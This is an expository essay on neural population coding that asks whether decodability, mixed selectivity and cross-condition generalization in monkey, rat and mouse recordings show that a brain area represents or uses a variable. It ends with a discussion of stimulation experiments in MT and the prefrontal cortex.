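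The two studies also used different species and tasks. The mouse data included an orbitofrontal region that did not pass the test for clusters, but the mice had a simpler decision to make than the rats, and a richer task might reveal groups. According to The Transmitter, Fusi and his colleagues accept that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations. The two studies together suggest that specialists exist in some frontal circuits, but that most neurons in the mouse cortex did not form clear groups in the task the mice performed.

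A decoder may be able to read out arbitrary groupings of conditions even when neurons are specialized. In mouse primary visual cortex, neurons formed significant clusters but separability was still near its maximum, probably because neurons within each cluster differed enough to add dimensions to the population's activity.

### When every area passes the test

If nearly every region scores close to the maximum, a high score doesn't set any one of them apart. If the primary visual cortex scores as high as the prefrontal cortex, the ability to decode arbitrary dichotomies from the prefrontal cortex is weak evidence of its role in flexible thought. A researcher who recorded only from the prefrontal cortex could miss this. The regions did differ on other measures, including the number of conditions their activity distinguished, their dimensionality measured by PCA and the variables to which their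 neurons responded most strongly.

If a decoder can read an unneeded variable as well as a needed one, its success with the needed variable is weak evidence that the area has a special role in the task. Researchers can check this by decoding unneeded variables, such as the width, from the same neurons and comparing the accuracies. Early in the XOR experiment, this comparison would have shown that the prefrontal cortex carried both the rule and irrelevant features. Later, accuracy held steady for the rule but fell for the width, which is better evidence that learning had shaped the responses around the task.

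The XOR experiment also shows that high separability in the prefrontal cortex can change over learning. Researchers recording from the same two monkeys a few weeks apart could have concluded from the first learning stage alone that prefrontal neurons mix everything at random, and from the last stage alone that they adapt to the task.

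## Does decoding show that the brain represents a variable?

Early in the XOR experiment, a decoder could read the width of the shape from the monkeys' prefrontal neurons, although the width never affected the reward. A researcher who treats decoding as proof of representation would have to say that the prefrontal cortex represented the width, along with every unnamed grouping of conditions that a decoder could read. The reasoning behind this has four steps, and they are not equally secure:

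1. A decoder can read the variable from the population's activity.
2. If a decoder can read a variable, it is available to later neurons.
3. If a variable is available to later neurons, they use it.
4. If later neurons use a variable in the right way, the population represents it.

### Where each step can fail

Testing a decoder on held-out trials can show that a variable is decodable, though the usual doubt remains about whether the decoder relies on that variable or on something correlated with it. Such tests provide no direct evidence for the other steps.

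A decodable variable may be unavailable to later neurons, because there may be no neuron that receives all the inputs the experimenter's decoder combines. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that connections between neurons are sparse, and that an area cannot use information from another area if it doesn't arrive quickly enough. They add that real neurons can do more than sum their inputs, so a linear decoder may be too strict a test in some ways and too lenient in others.

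An available variable may also go unused. Hu and colleagues note that decoders can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorize the object. Similarly, on colour trials, the motion signal reached prefrontal neurons but had little effect on the monkeys' choices. Bayones and colleagues describe this signal as "represented but not accumulated", using "represented" in the weaker sense of "decodable".

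Even when neurons clearly influence behaviour, it can be hard to tell what they represent. Baker and colleagues give the example of frogs catching prey. A part of the frog's brain called the optic tectum responds to moving dark spots and helps to trigger the strike. But frogs reportedly also strike at cardboard cutouts that share only a worm's general shape and movement, and researchers still debate exactly what the tectum's activity represents.

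High dimensionality mainly weakens one of the four steps, the inference that a variable is used because it is available. It makes nearly every variable decodable by a weighted sum, and therefore available, at least in principle, to a readout neuron. If only a few variables were available, it would be reasonable to guess that later neurons used most of them, but that guess is not reasonable when almost every variable is available. The last step depends on what the activity is for, so high dimensionality hardly affects it.

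### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues argue against the decoder's dictum, which they define as the principle that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is "strong evidence about what information those patterns represent". They argue that this principle is false. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. This definition is deliberately modest and close to how neuroscientists use the word, so their argument does not depend on a demanding philosophical theory.

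They first reconstruct the argument for the dictum. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity and reads it later, some decoder must be able to recover it. On a common view, a representation is a state that carries information in a format suited to its use. Linear decoders combine inputs much as neurons do, so the experimenter's decoder can stand in for the brain's own. If it succeeds, the brain can presumably use the same information.

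The weak point is using a decoder as a stand-in for the brain's own readout. Neuroscientists distrust nonlinear decoders because they can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear decoders are "informationally greedy" too. The fitting procedure searches for any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that sum.

Their main examples come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Decoders can read the orientation of a striped pattern from fMRI scans of the primary visual cortex. Many cells there respond to orientation, but voxels are too coarse to isolate the columns of cells that share a preferred orientation, and researchers disagree about what the decoders pick up. The decoders may detect a slight excess of cells with one preference in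 some voxels, a broad bias across the brain's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the pattern. A decoder can therefore succeed in an area that represents the variable and still rely on something else.

Decoding can also be more accurate in an area that is less specialised for the variable. Ritchie and colleagues cite an fMRI study in which decoding of motion was 86 percent accurate in the primary visual cortex but only 65 percent accurate in V5, an area specialised for motion. Most V5 cells respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex.

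Linking decoding to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues do not think it is enough to show that the brain represents a variable. They describe an fMRI experiment in which people had to tell shapes apart. Decoders could read the shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. Only decoding from the later area depended on whether the person answered correctly, which suggests that people relied on the information there. However, activity in the primary visual cortex can also predict whether somebody perceives a visual illusion, and it may do so by altering later processing without representing the illusion itself.

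They recommend testing a more specific link, in which a psychological model predicts behaviour from the arrangement of neural responses. For example, people should take longer to categorize an object if the neural response to it lies close to the decoder's boundary, where the evidence is weak. Two studies found this pattern.

The fMRI examples are less troubling for recordings of spikes. Neurons receive spikes as input, not voxels, so a decoder fitted to spikes at least works on the right kind of signal. But when neurons mix variables nonlinearly, a linear decoder fitted to spikes can also find suitable weights for almost any labelling of the conditions, whether or not later neurons use that labelling.

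Successful decoding is stronger evidence that a population represents a variable when decoders rarely succeed with variables the population does not represent. How often they succeed with such variables differs between populations and experiments, so calling the dictum false is a little too general.

### What a real neuron could read

A defender of the dictum can reply that a linearly decodable variable must be accessible to the rest of the brain, not just present, because a real neuron could compute the same weighted sum. Fusi and colleagues use a linear readout in this way, as a conservative test. They assume that if a simple artificial network can extract some information, the brain can too.

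A linear readout can reveal real differences between brain areas that a measure of total information would miss. Fusi and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys that searched for targets among distractors. Two neighbouring areas, the inferotemporal and perirhinal cortex, contained similar amounts of information about the task, but a linear readout could extract it more easily from the perirhinal cortex.

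The reply is most persuasive when the brain needs many stages of processing to make a variable accessible. For example, it takes many stages to turn retinal activity into a format from which a single neuron could detect a cat, and it would be odd for the brain to do this if nothing used the result. Baker and colleagues call it a reasonable assumption that the brain uses relevant information in an easily decodable format, though not one that always holds.

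But a variable can also become accessible without any process dedicated to making it so. Random connections and a threshold can make nearly every two-way labelling of the conditions accessible at once, so accessibility does not show which few labellings later neurons read. A readout neuron has only one set of connection strengths at a time, so it reads one labelling. If, for illustration, 10,000 neurons each read a different labelling of the 24 conditions in the picture-memory experiment, together they would read fewer than one in 1,600 of the 16.8 million possible labellings. An experimenter's decoder could also succeed with nearly all of the others.

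Jazayeri and Ostojic also doubt that the brain generally reads out neural activity the way an experimenter's decoder does. They think linear decodability is easiest to interpret in early sensory and late motor areas. Activity in the motor cortex, for example, ultimately has to drive the neurons that control muscles. For the higher areas in between, they see no prior reason to assume that the brain uses the decoders that experimenters fit.

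More refined measures of information have the same problem. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* defines sensitivity as the share of the uncertainty about a variable that the neural response removes, and specificity as the share of the response's variability that the variable explains. Suppose 24 equally common conditions each produce a distinct, noiseless response. The response's variability is then log₂24, or about 4.6 bits. Any labelling that splits the conditions into two groups of 12 accounts for one bit, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 1/4.6, or about 0.22. More than 1.3 million arbitrary splits therefore get the same scores as the split between recall and recognition.

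Using more conditions makes the reply stronger. If responses span 24 dimensions, counting the threshold as one, a linear decoder can read every labelling of 24 conditions but, by Cover's count, fewer than one in a million labellings of 100 conditions. Near-perfect decoding of a variable across 100 conditions would be hard to dismiss as a by-product of high dimensionality, unless the dimensionality grew with the number of conditions. This is one reason the inference is safer for object categories in late visual areas, where researchers can show many different cats and dogs, than for a prefrontal experiment with eight conditions.

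### How much a success should change belief

How strongly successful decoding suggests that a brain area represents a variable depends heavily on the variables that the area does not represent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher considers 1,000 candidate variables and the area represents 300 of them. Before any decoding, the probability that it represents a given variable is 0.3. A decoder succeeds with 95 percent of the represented variables, or 285 of the 300.

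If the decoder also succeeds with 10 percent of the 700 unrepresented variables, that adds 70 successes. Represented variables then account for 285 of 355 successes, so a success raises the probability that a variable is represented from 0.3 to about 0.80. If the decoder succeeds with 90 percent of them, that adds 630 successes. Represented variables then account for only 285 of 915, and the probability rises to about 0.31.

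Successful decoding multiplies the odds that the brain represents the variable by the ratio of the two success rates. The ratio is 95/10 = 9.5 in the first case and 95/90, or about 1.06, in the second. The decoder may be equally accurate for the variable of interest in both cases, so a researcher who decodes only that variable cannot tell which case applies.

A higher starting probability does not make the decoder more informative. If the researcher had started at 0.9, perhaps because the animal could not do the task without the variable, successful decoding in the second case would raise the probability only to about 0.905. Nearly all of that confidence would come from the animal's behaviour, which shows only that some part of the brain represents the variable, not necessarily the part under study.

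A success rate of 90 percent for unrepresented variables is plausible. In one study, about that share of random dichotomies could be decoded across most of the mouse cortex, although the study's threshold was lenient. A researcher can estimate the rate for a given experiment by decoding arbitrary groupings of the same conditions from the same neurons.

Requiring higher accuracy may restore some of decoding's value as evidence. Suppose that 60 percent of represented variables reach an accuracy of 90 percent, but only 20 percent of unrepresented variables do. Reaching that accuracy would raise the probability that a variable is represented from 0.3 to about 0.56. This works only if representation tends to increase accuracy, and the fMRI results for V5 show that it does not always do so. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* also notes that decoding gives only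 a lower bound on the information present. Lower accuracy may simply mean that the decoder is a poor fit for the variable.

### A reserve for future tasks

The example treats each variable as either represented or not. A neuroscientist might object that an unused variable can still be represented, because the animal may need it later. Fusi and colleagues note that training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40 percent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each neuron could serve only one task, a monkey would run out of prefrontal neurons after learning two or three such tasks. The same neurons must therefore take part in many tasks, and it may be useful for them to carry more information than the current task requires.

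Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, took a similar view of the parietal cortex. They recorded from rats making decisions with more than one sense, and found that selectivity for different task features was spread randomly across neurons. They suggested that these neurons form a network that is "decoded according to the animal's present needs".

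On this view, a population could represent an unused variable in a dispositional sense, meaning that the variable would affect behaviour if the animal came to need it. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls makes no difference to a rat running along the corridors, but it would matter if the rat had to climb out. They describe a common sense of the word "representation" that requires only this potential for use.

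The dispositional view is convincing for variables that the animal has needed before or is likely to need again, such as motion on colour trials. Some variables that seem unnecessary may even be useful at the time. To learn that a shape's width does not predict the reward, a monkey has to compare widths with rewards, so width may have mattered for learning early in the XOR experiment.

It is much less convincing for unnamed groupings. A telephone directory lists every subscriber's number, so a reader could use it to find the numbers of any group of subscribers, but few people would say that it represents each of those groups. Similarly, a prefrontal population might represent 24 combinations of pictures and tasks without representing all 16.8 million ways of labelling them. Evolution or learning may have favoured a general ability to read out new groupings, but that does not give every grouping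 its own function.

The reserve view also predicts that the neural code should be largely independent of the task. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022) explains that this follows from random mixing, which makes behaviour flexible. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* contradicts a strong version of this prediction. The width and other features became harder to decode as the monkeys learned the XOR rule, whereas a reserve for every possible task should not shrink when one task becomes familiar. A weaker version of the view, in which the cortex keeps information that is occasionally useful, fits these results better.

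The loss of variety did not obviously make the monkeys less flexible. When the new colours appeared, the monkeys learned to abandon unrewarded trials faster than they had with the original colours (p = 0.003). However, the new colours followed the old rule, so this result doesn't show how well the monkeys would have handled a different task. A more direct test would measure decoding accuracy for several unused groupings, then train animals to respond to each one. If the reserve view is right, animals should learn the well-decoded groupings faster.

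Mixing may exist for reasons other than future tasks. If it protects information from noise, as Johnston and colleagues propose, unused variables might be decodable as a side effect. Even where the dispositional claim is correct, a variable's potential use cannot explain the animal's current behavior.

### When decoding fails

In a high-dimensional population, a decoder's failure might be more informative than its success. In the invented example, the decoder fails with 15 of the 300 represented variables. If it succeeds with 90 percent of the unrepresented variables, it fails with the other 70. Represented variables therefore account for 15 of the 85 failures, so a failure lowers the probability that a variable is represented from 0.3 to about 0.18. A success raises it only to 0.31, but fewer than one in ten tests fail.

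The calculation assumes that the decoder misses only 5 percent of represented variables, but it can miss far more in a small recording. In the earlier example, where two conditions differ by only 1 spike per second in each neuron, the best linear decoder using ten neurons is right on 62 percent of trials. On 50 test trials, it would need at least 32 correct answers to beat guessing at the usual 5 percent threshold, and it would get fewer than that slightly more than half the time. With 100 neurons, it would almost never get fewer than 32.

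When recordings are weak, a failure to decode a variable is nearly as uninformative as a success. If weak recordings reduced the success rates to 50 percent for represented variables and 45 percent for unrepresented ones, a failure would lower the probability that the brain represents the variable only from 0.3 to 0.28.

A measurement method can also miss information that neurons carry. Ritchie and colleagues describe a comparison of fMRI with single-neuron recordings in areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. Both methods revealed the angle from which the monkey saw a face. In the areas nearest the front, single neurons also carried strong information about whose face it was, but decoders could not recover this from the fMRI scans.

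Even with good recordings, a decoder can fail because of the information's format. Baker and colleagues explain that a decoding experiment tests two ideas together, that the information is present and that it is in a format the decoder can read. For example, if a linear decoder cannot read the correct action from the additive code for picture and rule, that excludes a one-step readout but not one that takes more steps.

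Researchers can check some of these explanations. If accuracy is still rising as they add neurons, they probably recorded too few. If they can decode other variables well from the same neurons and trials, noise that affects all variables equally cannot explain the failure. In the XOR experiment, accuracy for the width fell while accuracy for the XOR held steady, so a general decline in recording quality probably did not cause the fall. Researchers can also calculate the smallest difference in firing that their decoder would have detected reliably. If decoding fails, any difference a linear decoder could use is probably smaller than that. This conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that the area carries no information about the variable.

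## Whether the geometry of the responses is better evidence

When a decoder can read nearly every grouping of the conditions from a population, its success with one variable is very weak evidence that the brain represents that variable. A test that arbitrary groupings usually fail would be more informative. Several neuroscientists have proposed such a test, which depends on how the population responses are arranged, not only on whether some boundary separates them.

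### Leaving out whole conditions

Suppose one population has an additive code for picture and rule, while another responds to each of the four conditions with its own random pattern. If noise is modest and the populations are large, a linear decoder can read the picture from both. Testing the decoder on new trials doesn't distinguish them, because the training set already contains other trials of every condition. In the random population, the fitted weights are in effect a list of the patterns that happen to go with the dog, and a new trial of one of those conditions produces a pattern close to one already listed.

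Cross-condition generalization is how well a decoder works on conditions that were not in its training set. With four conditions, a researcher can train a decoder to identify the picture using trials under the cat rule, then test it on trials under the dog rule. Here are invented firing rates for two neurons with linear mixed selectivity, and the weighted sum that a simple decoder would use.

| | Cat, cat rule | Dog, cat rule | Cat, dog rule | Dog, dog rule |
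|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 10 | 18 | 14 | 22 |
| Neuron 2 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 × neuron 1 + neuron 2 | 34 | 54 | 34 | 54 |

Under the cat rule, the dog raises neuron 1 by 8 and neuron 2 by 4, so the decoder gives neuron 1 twice the weight of neuron 2 and puts the threshold at 44. The same weights and threshold work under the dog rule. In any additive code, the population response is *a* + *bx* + *cy*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are now lists with one number per neuron. Replacing the cat with the dog changes the response by *b* under either rule, so the direction for *x* is the same at both values of *y*.

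In the fully mixed code, each of four neurons fires for one condition only. A decoder fitted under the cat rule gives a positive weight to the "dog, cat rule" neuron, a negative weight to the "cat, cat rule" neuron and no weight to the other two, which are silent under that rule. Under the dog rule, only those two neurons fire, so the weighted sum is zero for both pictures and the decoder is at chance. A decoder fitted on all four conditions would still identify the picture perfectly.

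Random patterns give much the same result in a large population. With 200 neurons, the cat-to-dog directions under the two rules are within about 8 degrees of perpendicular 95 percent of the time. Each held-out response therefore falls on an arbitrary side of the boundary. Accuracy averages 50 percent but varies a lot. If noise is small, both held-out conditions land on the correct side by luck about one time in five. This is why Bernardi and colleagues compare generalization with that in a model that puts the conditions at random positions. Shuffling trial labels, the usual way to estimate chance, would make lucky arrangements look significant.

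Generalization accuracy can also fall below chance. If the decoder in the table learned to tell "release" from "hold" under the cat rule, it would treat 34 as "release" and 54 as "hold", and would be wrong on every trial under the dog rule. Such consistent failure is also a sign of structure, since a random code would rarely produce it in every split of the conditions.

A decoder can fail under a new rule even when the code is additive. Suppose the dog rule raised neuron 2 by 8 instead of lowering it by 8. The weighted sums under the dog rule would be 50 for the cat and 70 for the dog. Both exceed 44, so the decoder would call every picture a dog, even though the direction still separates the pictures. Bernardi and colleagues therefore also report a parallelism score, which such shifts do not affect. It is the cosine of the angle between the directions for a variable in different conditions,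 so it is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

### Sparse responses and the trade-off

Kaufman and colleagues list the loss of generalization as one drawback of nonlinear mixing, because a neuron's response to one variable changes when another variable does. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi showed in 2013 that the size of this loss depends on how sparse the responses are, meaning how few cells are active in each condition. They modelled cells that mix two sources of input through random connections, and tested how well a simple readout could discriminate between similar combinations while tolerating noise in each. In the realistic cases they analysed, the balance between discrimination and noise tolerance was best when a cell responded to about 10 percent of the inputs.

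They used "generalization" to mean a consistent response to noisy versions of the same input, which is a weaker requirement than success on new conditions. A simplified version of their model shows how sparseness affects both. Each cell adds a random input for the picture to an equally strong random input for the rule, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the responses sparser. The table assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that noise lowers the correlation between a cell's total inputs on two presentations of the same condition to 0.9.

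| Share of cells active | Active cells that fire again on a noisy repeat | Active cells that still fire when the picture changes | Parallelism for the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 67% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 69% | 32% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 54% | 13% | 0.14 |

When half the cells are active, two conditions that share a rule also share two-thirds of their active cells, which makes them hard to tell apart. When only 1 percent are active, the two conditions share few active cells, but a noisy repeat of a single condition also loses nearly half of its active cells. The directions that encode the picture under the two rules become less parallel as fewer cells are active.

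Insects seem to face a similar problem. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* discusses how a fly encodes smells with roughly 2,000 cells in a brain structure important for learning. If each smell activated a single cell, the fly could encode at most 2,000 smells and would miss a smell whenever the cell for it failed to respond. Some overlap between the cells that respond to different smells also helps the fly treat similar mixtures alike. The best level of activity can change, though. In the model used in *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations*, it was initially around 10 to 15 percent, close to the earlier result, but fell to 4 or 5 percent when new cells kept replacing old ones.

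The same responses can have both separability and cross-condition generalization. In an earlier example, the responses differed by 20 spikes per second along the picture and rule axes and by only 2 along an action axis, but a decoder could still read the correct action. The small difference along the action axis changes the picture direction by only 11 degrees from one rule to the other, so a decoder for the picture also generalizes almost perfectly across rules. A slightly bent parallelogram can therefore have both properties, provided that the noise is small compared with the bend.

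### Context in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex

Bernardi and colleagues looked for this combination in monkeys that had to reverse their responses to four pictures whenever the context switched. Switches came without a signal after 50 to 70 trials, so the monkeys could infer the context only from recent events. They usually got the first picture after a switch wrong, but were then above chance on pictures they had not yet seen since the switch, which suggests that they inferred the context.

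The team recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the lobe's upper side). For each of the 35 balanced dichotomies of the eight conditions, they trained decoders on some of the conditions and tested them on the rest, then averaged the results over the possible choices of training conditions.

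Just before a new picture could affect the neurons, most of the 35 dichotomies were decodable on held-out trials in all three areas, but very few generalized to held-out conditions. Context and the previous trial's reward generalized in every area. The previous action generalized in both frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although it was decodable there. These three variables define the task, and the method did not favour them over the other dichotomies.

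The team also checked whether a purely additive code could explain the results. They placed eight simulated conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted the lengths of its sides until the three variables generalized as well as they did in the recordings. In 100 simulations for each area, average separability never reached the recorded value. The real code therefore had enough nonlinear mixing to make many other groupings of the conditions decodable, while the coding direction for each main variable stayed roughly parallel across conditions.

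A decoder could read the context with about 90 percent accuracy both from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the 900 milliseconds beginning shortly after the picture appeared, and from the anterior cingulate cortex before the picture appeared. Generalization was at chance in the first case and about 80 percent in the second, a difference that ordinary decoding could not have revealed. Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, found a similar contrast between areas in macaques that were free to look at each other. Decoders could read from all four recorded areas whether a monkey was looking at a face or an object and how socially engaged it was, but both variables generalized in only two, the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex.

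Bernardi and colleagues also trained an artificial network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above or below 4.5. They designed the task so that the images did not favour any of the 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four. After training, a decoder could read all 35 splits from the network's last hidden layer, with 96 percent accuracy on average, but only the two trained splits generalized significantly. This is unusually clear evidence for the test, because the researchers knew which variables the system had to compute.

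### A link to mistakes

The team found that generalization for context was lower on error trials than on correct trials, by 0.107 in the hippocampus (p ≈ 0.001), 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (p ≈ 0.01) and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex (p ≈ 0.02). Ordinary decoding accuracy for context did not fall significantly. This may mean that the arrangement of the responses, rather than the mere presence of information, mattered for the monkeys' performance.

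The results don't support such a sharp contrast. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same three areas, nearly as much as generalization fell in the two frontal ones. The standard deviations were about 0.1 for the decoding estimates and 0.03 to 0.04 for generalization, so the analysis measured the change in generalization more precisely, but decoding accuracy may have changed by a similar amount.

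Even a firm link would not show that the monkeys relied on generalization. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the monkeys had already seen every condition many times, so these conditions were new only to the decoder. They also note that a monkey could solve the task by memorizing a large table of trial sequences, without any general code for context.

The XOR experiment partly answers the first concern, because its second set of colours was new to the monkeys. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that a context decoder fitted on one pair of colours in this experiment worked on the other pair by the end of learning.

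### Four properties behind generalization

Parallel directions are only one reason a readout may transfer to new situations. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a theory that predicts generalization from four measurable properties of a population's activity. Albert Wakhloo, William Slatton and SueYeon Chung published the theory in *Nature Neuroscience*. The theory concerns sets of tasks that depend on the same underlying variables, as tasks about the picture and tasks about the rule might.

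One of the four is the correlation between neural activity and those variables. If the neurons hardly respond to the picture, no arrangement of their responses will help. Another is the dimension of the activity, or the number of independent directions it spans. A third is how well the population keeps different variables in separate directions, called signal-signal factorization in the theory. In the two-neuron example, this distinguished the dog rule that left the weighted sum for each picture unchanged from the one that pushed both sums over the threshold.

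The remaining property, signal-noise factorization, is the separation of the variables from noise. Two populations can differ in this property even if their average responses are identical in every condition, so a measure based only on average responses would miss the difference. If changes in alertness push the activity along the picture axis in one population and along an unrelated axis in the other, a decoder for the picture will make more errors in the first, even though the conditions form the same parallelogram in both.

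The team combined these properties in one formula, which predicted performance in two kinds of artificial network and in recordings from rats and monkeys. The properties can trade off against each other. For example, more dimensions may come with a weaker correlation between the activity and the variables, so two quite different codes can generalize equally well. A good generalization score therefore cannot identify the code that produced it, although measuring all four properties would narrow the possibilities.

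The theory also predicts that the best geometry depends on experience. With few examples, a readout does better if the population's responses vary mainly with the most informative variables, because a decoder trained on little data fits chance differences along the other directions. With many examples, it does better if the responses also spread out along the less informative variables. John reports that artificial networks and recordings from rats followed this pattern during learning. In the XOR experiment, the monkeys' neural responses seem to have changed in the opposite direction, from varied to more uniform. But the monkeys were learning a single rule, and the theory concerns performance over many tasks, so the two results may be compatible.

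### Passing the test without being used

A population can inherit generalization from its inputs. For example, the randomly connected cells in the sparseness table are untrained and no later cell receives their output, but their inputs already represent the picture and the rule separately. Thresholding makes the directions for the picture less parallel, but not perpendicular. With half the cells active, a held-out response is on average on the correct side of the boundary and half as far from it as a training response. Given enough cells and little noise, a decoder for the picture would classify every held-out condition correctly.

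The same could happen with any sensory feature that reaches an area through its own input, even one the animal has no use for. If neurons responded to a shape's width in roughly the same way whatever its colour, width would generalize across colours before the animal had learned anything about either. Unnamed groupings are therefore too easy a comparison for a sensory variable. To tell whether generalization for colour means anything, researchers should compare it with generalization for other visible features that the animal has no use for.

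This affects how strong each of Bernardi's results is as evidence. The previous reward and action may generalize simply because drinking juice or releasing a button feels much the same in both contexts. The hidden context is harder to explain this way, because no picture, action or reward was specific to one context. The trials in each context had in common only that they tended to follow one another. The neurons must have acquired the grouping from experience, as Bernardi and colleagues argue.

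The design of a task can also rule out inherited structure. In Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, two monkeys saw two displays of 1, 3 or 9 dots and judged whether the numbers matched. Only later did a coloured cue tell them which movement would report "same" and which "different". The researchers recorded 691 prefrontal neurons and could decode the judgement with almost 100 percent accuracy from activity before the cue appeared. This code did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen. The pairs that count as "same" (1 and 1, 3 and 3, 9 and 9) have no number in common, and the monkey could not yet plan a movement, so neither the displays nor the action easily explains the result.

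But even a code shaped by learning may have no effect on present behaviour, because geometry describes the responses, not what later cells do with them. In the thermostat example, an electrician could train a decoder to read the season from the current on weekdays and use it successfully at weekends, even though the heater does not use the season. If a surgeon could cut every fibre leaving a brain area without changing its activity, the area would still show cross-condition generalization but could no longer influence later cells.

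### Being used without passing the test

A variable can also guide behaviour without generalizing. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a maze experiment in which the XOR of two cues gave the reward's location. The researchers used light to disrupt different parts of the cortex and found that the mice needed a network at the rear to perform accurately. Within this network, the information about the reward's location came from cells that each responded to a single type of trial. A population of only such cells would be like the fully mixed code for picture and rule, in which a decoder fitted on half the conditions is at chance on the others. However, the disruption doesn't isolate the contribution of these cells.

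In some tasks, perfect generalization would be a handicap. Suppose a monkey sees one gamble on the left of a screen and another on the right, and remembers both. If a gamble's value changes the neurons' activity by the same amount on either side, a high value on the left and a low one on the right produce the same total activity as the reverse. The monkey would know both values but not which side each was on.

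Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2022), in *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, recorded 929 neurons in five reward-responsive areas while monkeys made such choices. In every area, the directions for left and right values were less parallel than noise alone would explain, though in four of the five they still partly overlapped. The monkeys chose the less valuable gamble less often in sessions when the directions were closer to a right angle. This is a correlation between sessions, but it suggests that keeping the two gambles apart may require some loss of generalization. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, address a similar problem in people who chased virtual prey with a joystick, where neurons had to represent the positions of the player, the prey and a predator distinctly.

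The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in Bernardi's experiment may be another case. Generalization for context was at chance there just after the picture appeared, when the monkey had to combine the picture with the context to choose an action. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that nonlinear mixing of the two might explain both the loss of generalization and the rise in separability at that time. Their time window also included activity after the decision, so they could not test this directly. If they are right, a researcher who required generalization as proof of use would fail to count the context as used while the monkey was using it.

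### Stimulating two areas that carry the same variables

To show that geometry matters for behaviour, researchers have to intervene, for example by disturbing the geometry. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that high-frequency electrical stimulation increased the dimensionality of cortical activity before movements and reduced cross-condition generalization. But such stimulation probably changes much else in the cortex, so any effect on movement would be hard to attribute to the geometry.

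In *Information formatting in neuronal populations predicts differential functional contributions to behavior*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2026) compared the middle temporal area (MT, the motion area also known as V5) with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Both areas carry the same variables but in different arrangements, and they tested whether the arrangement predicted what would happen when they stimulated each area.

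Two monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction by looking at a point on a surrounding ring. They earned more juice for accurate answers, but coloured parts of the ring also increased or decreased the reward. Over 41,106 choices, their answers followed the motion but shifted towards the part of the ring that earned more juice.

Decoders could read both motion and reward from both areas. In MT, the directions for the two variables were largely separate. In the prefrontal cortex they overlapped more, and the same activity could correspond to different motions depending on the reward. The two-neuron example with the shifted threshold shows that overlap alone doesn't imply nonlinear mixing, so the team also measured how much of the variance came from interactions between motion and reward. The difference between the areas remained after the team removed signals related to the monkey's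 choice.

The team then built an artificial network with two modules. The first received the motion and the positions of the high and low rewards and had to output them separately, which gave it an arrangement like MT's. The second used those outputs to estimate the reward for every possible choice, and developed a joint arrangement like the one in the prefrontal cortex. The network chose the direction with the highest estimate.

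When the researchers artificially activated units in the first module, the network chose a direction between the true motion and the one those units preferred. When they activated units in the second module, it almost always chose either the true direction or the one those units preferred.

Electrical stimulation in the monkeys gave the same pattern. At 50 sites in MT, it shifted choices to about midway between the direction of motion and the site's preferred direction. At 38 sites in the prefrontal cortex, it produced two separate groups of choices, one near each direction. Prefrontal stimulation also had a much stronger effect when the larger reward lay in the site's preferred direction, but reward did not detectably change the effect of stimulating MT. Both results fit the idea that motion and reward are separate in MT and combined in the prefrontal cortex.

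One simpler explanation is that stimulation was stronger, relative to the dots, in one of the areas. In an earlier version of the study, *Linking neural population formatting to function*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025) tested this by making the motion harder to see. Stimulation then had more influence in both areas, but choices still fell in between after MT stimulation and split into two groups after prefrontal stimulation.

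The stimulation experiment is better evidence about function than decoding alone. The reward could be decoded from MT, but decoding did not indicate that stimulation there would have the same effect whatever the reward. The experiment also shows that artificial activity in either area can change a choice. It doesn't show that the monkeys used the reward signal in MT, and since the effect of stimulation didn't depend on the reward, it gives no reason to think they did.

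It is less clear that the arrangement made the difference, because the two modules also sit at different stages and had to compute different things. Extra activity at an early stage would shift the estimate of the motion, which leads to a compromise. Extra activity at a stage that compares the rewards of possible choices could create a second peak, and the network would pick whichever peak was higher. A researcher who knew only that MT comes early and the prefrontal cortex late might have made the same prediction without measuring any angles. Earlier experiments had already found compromises after MT stimulation, so the prefrontal result was the more demanding test.

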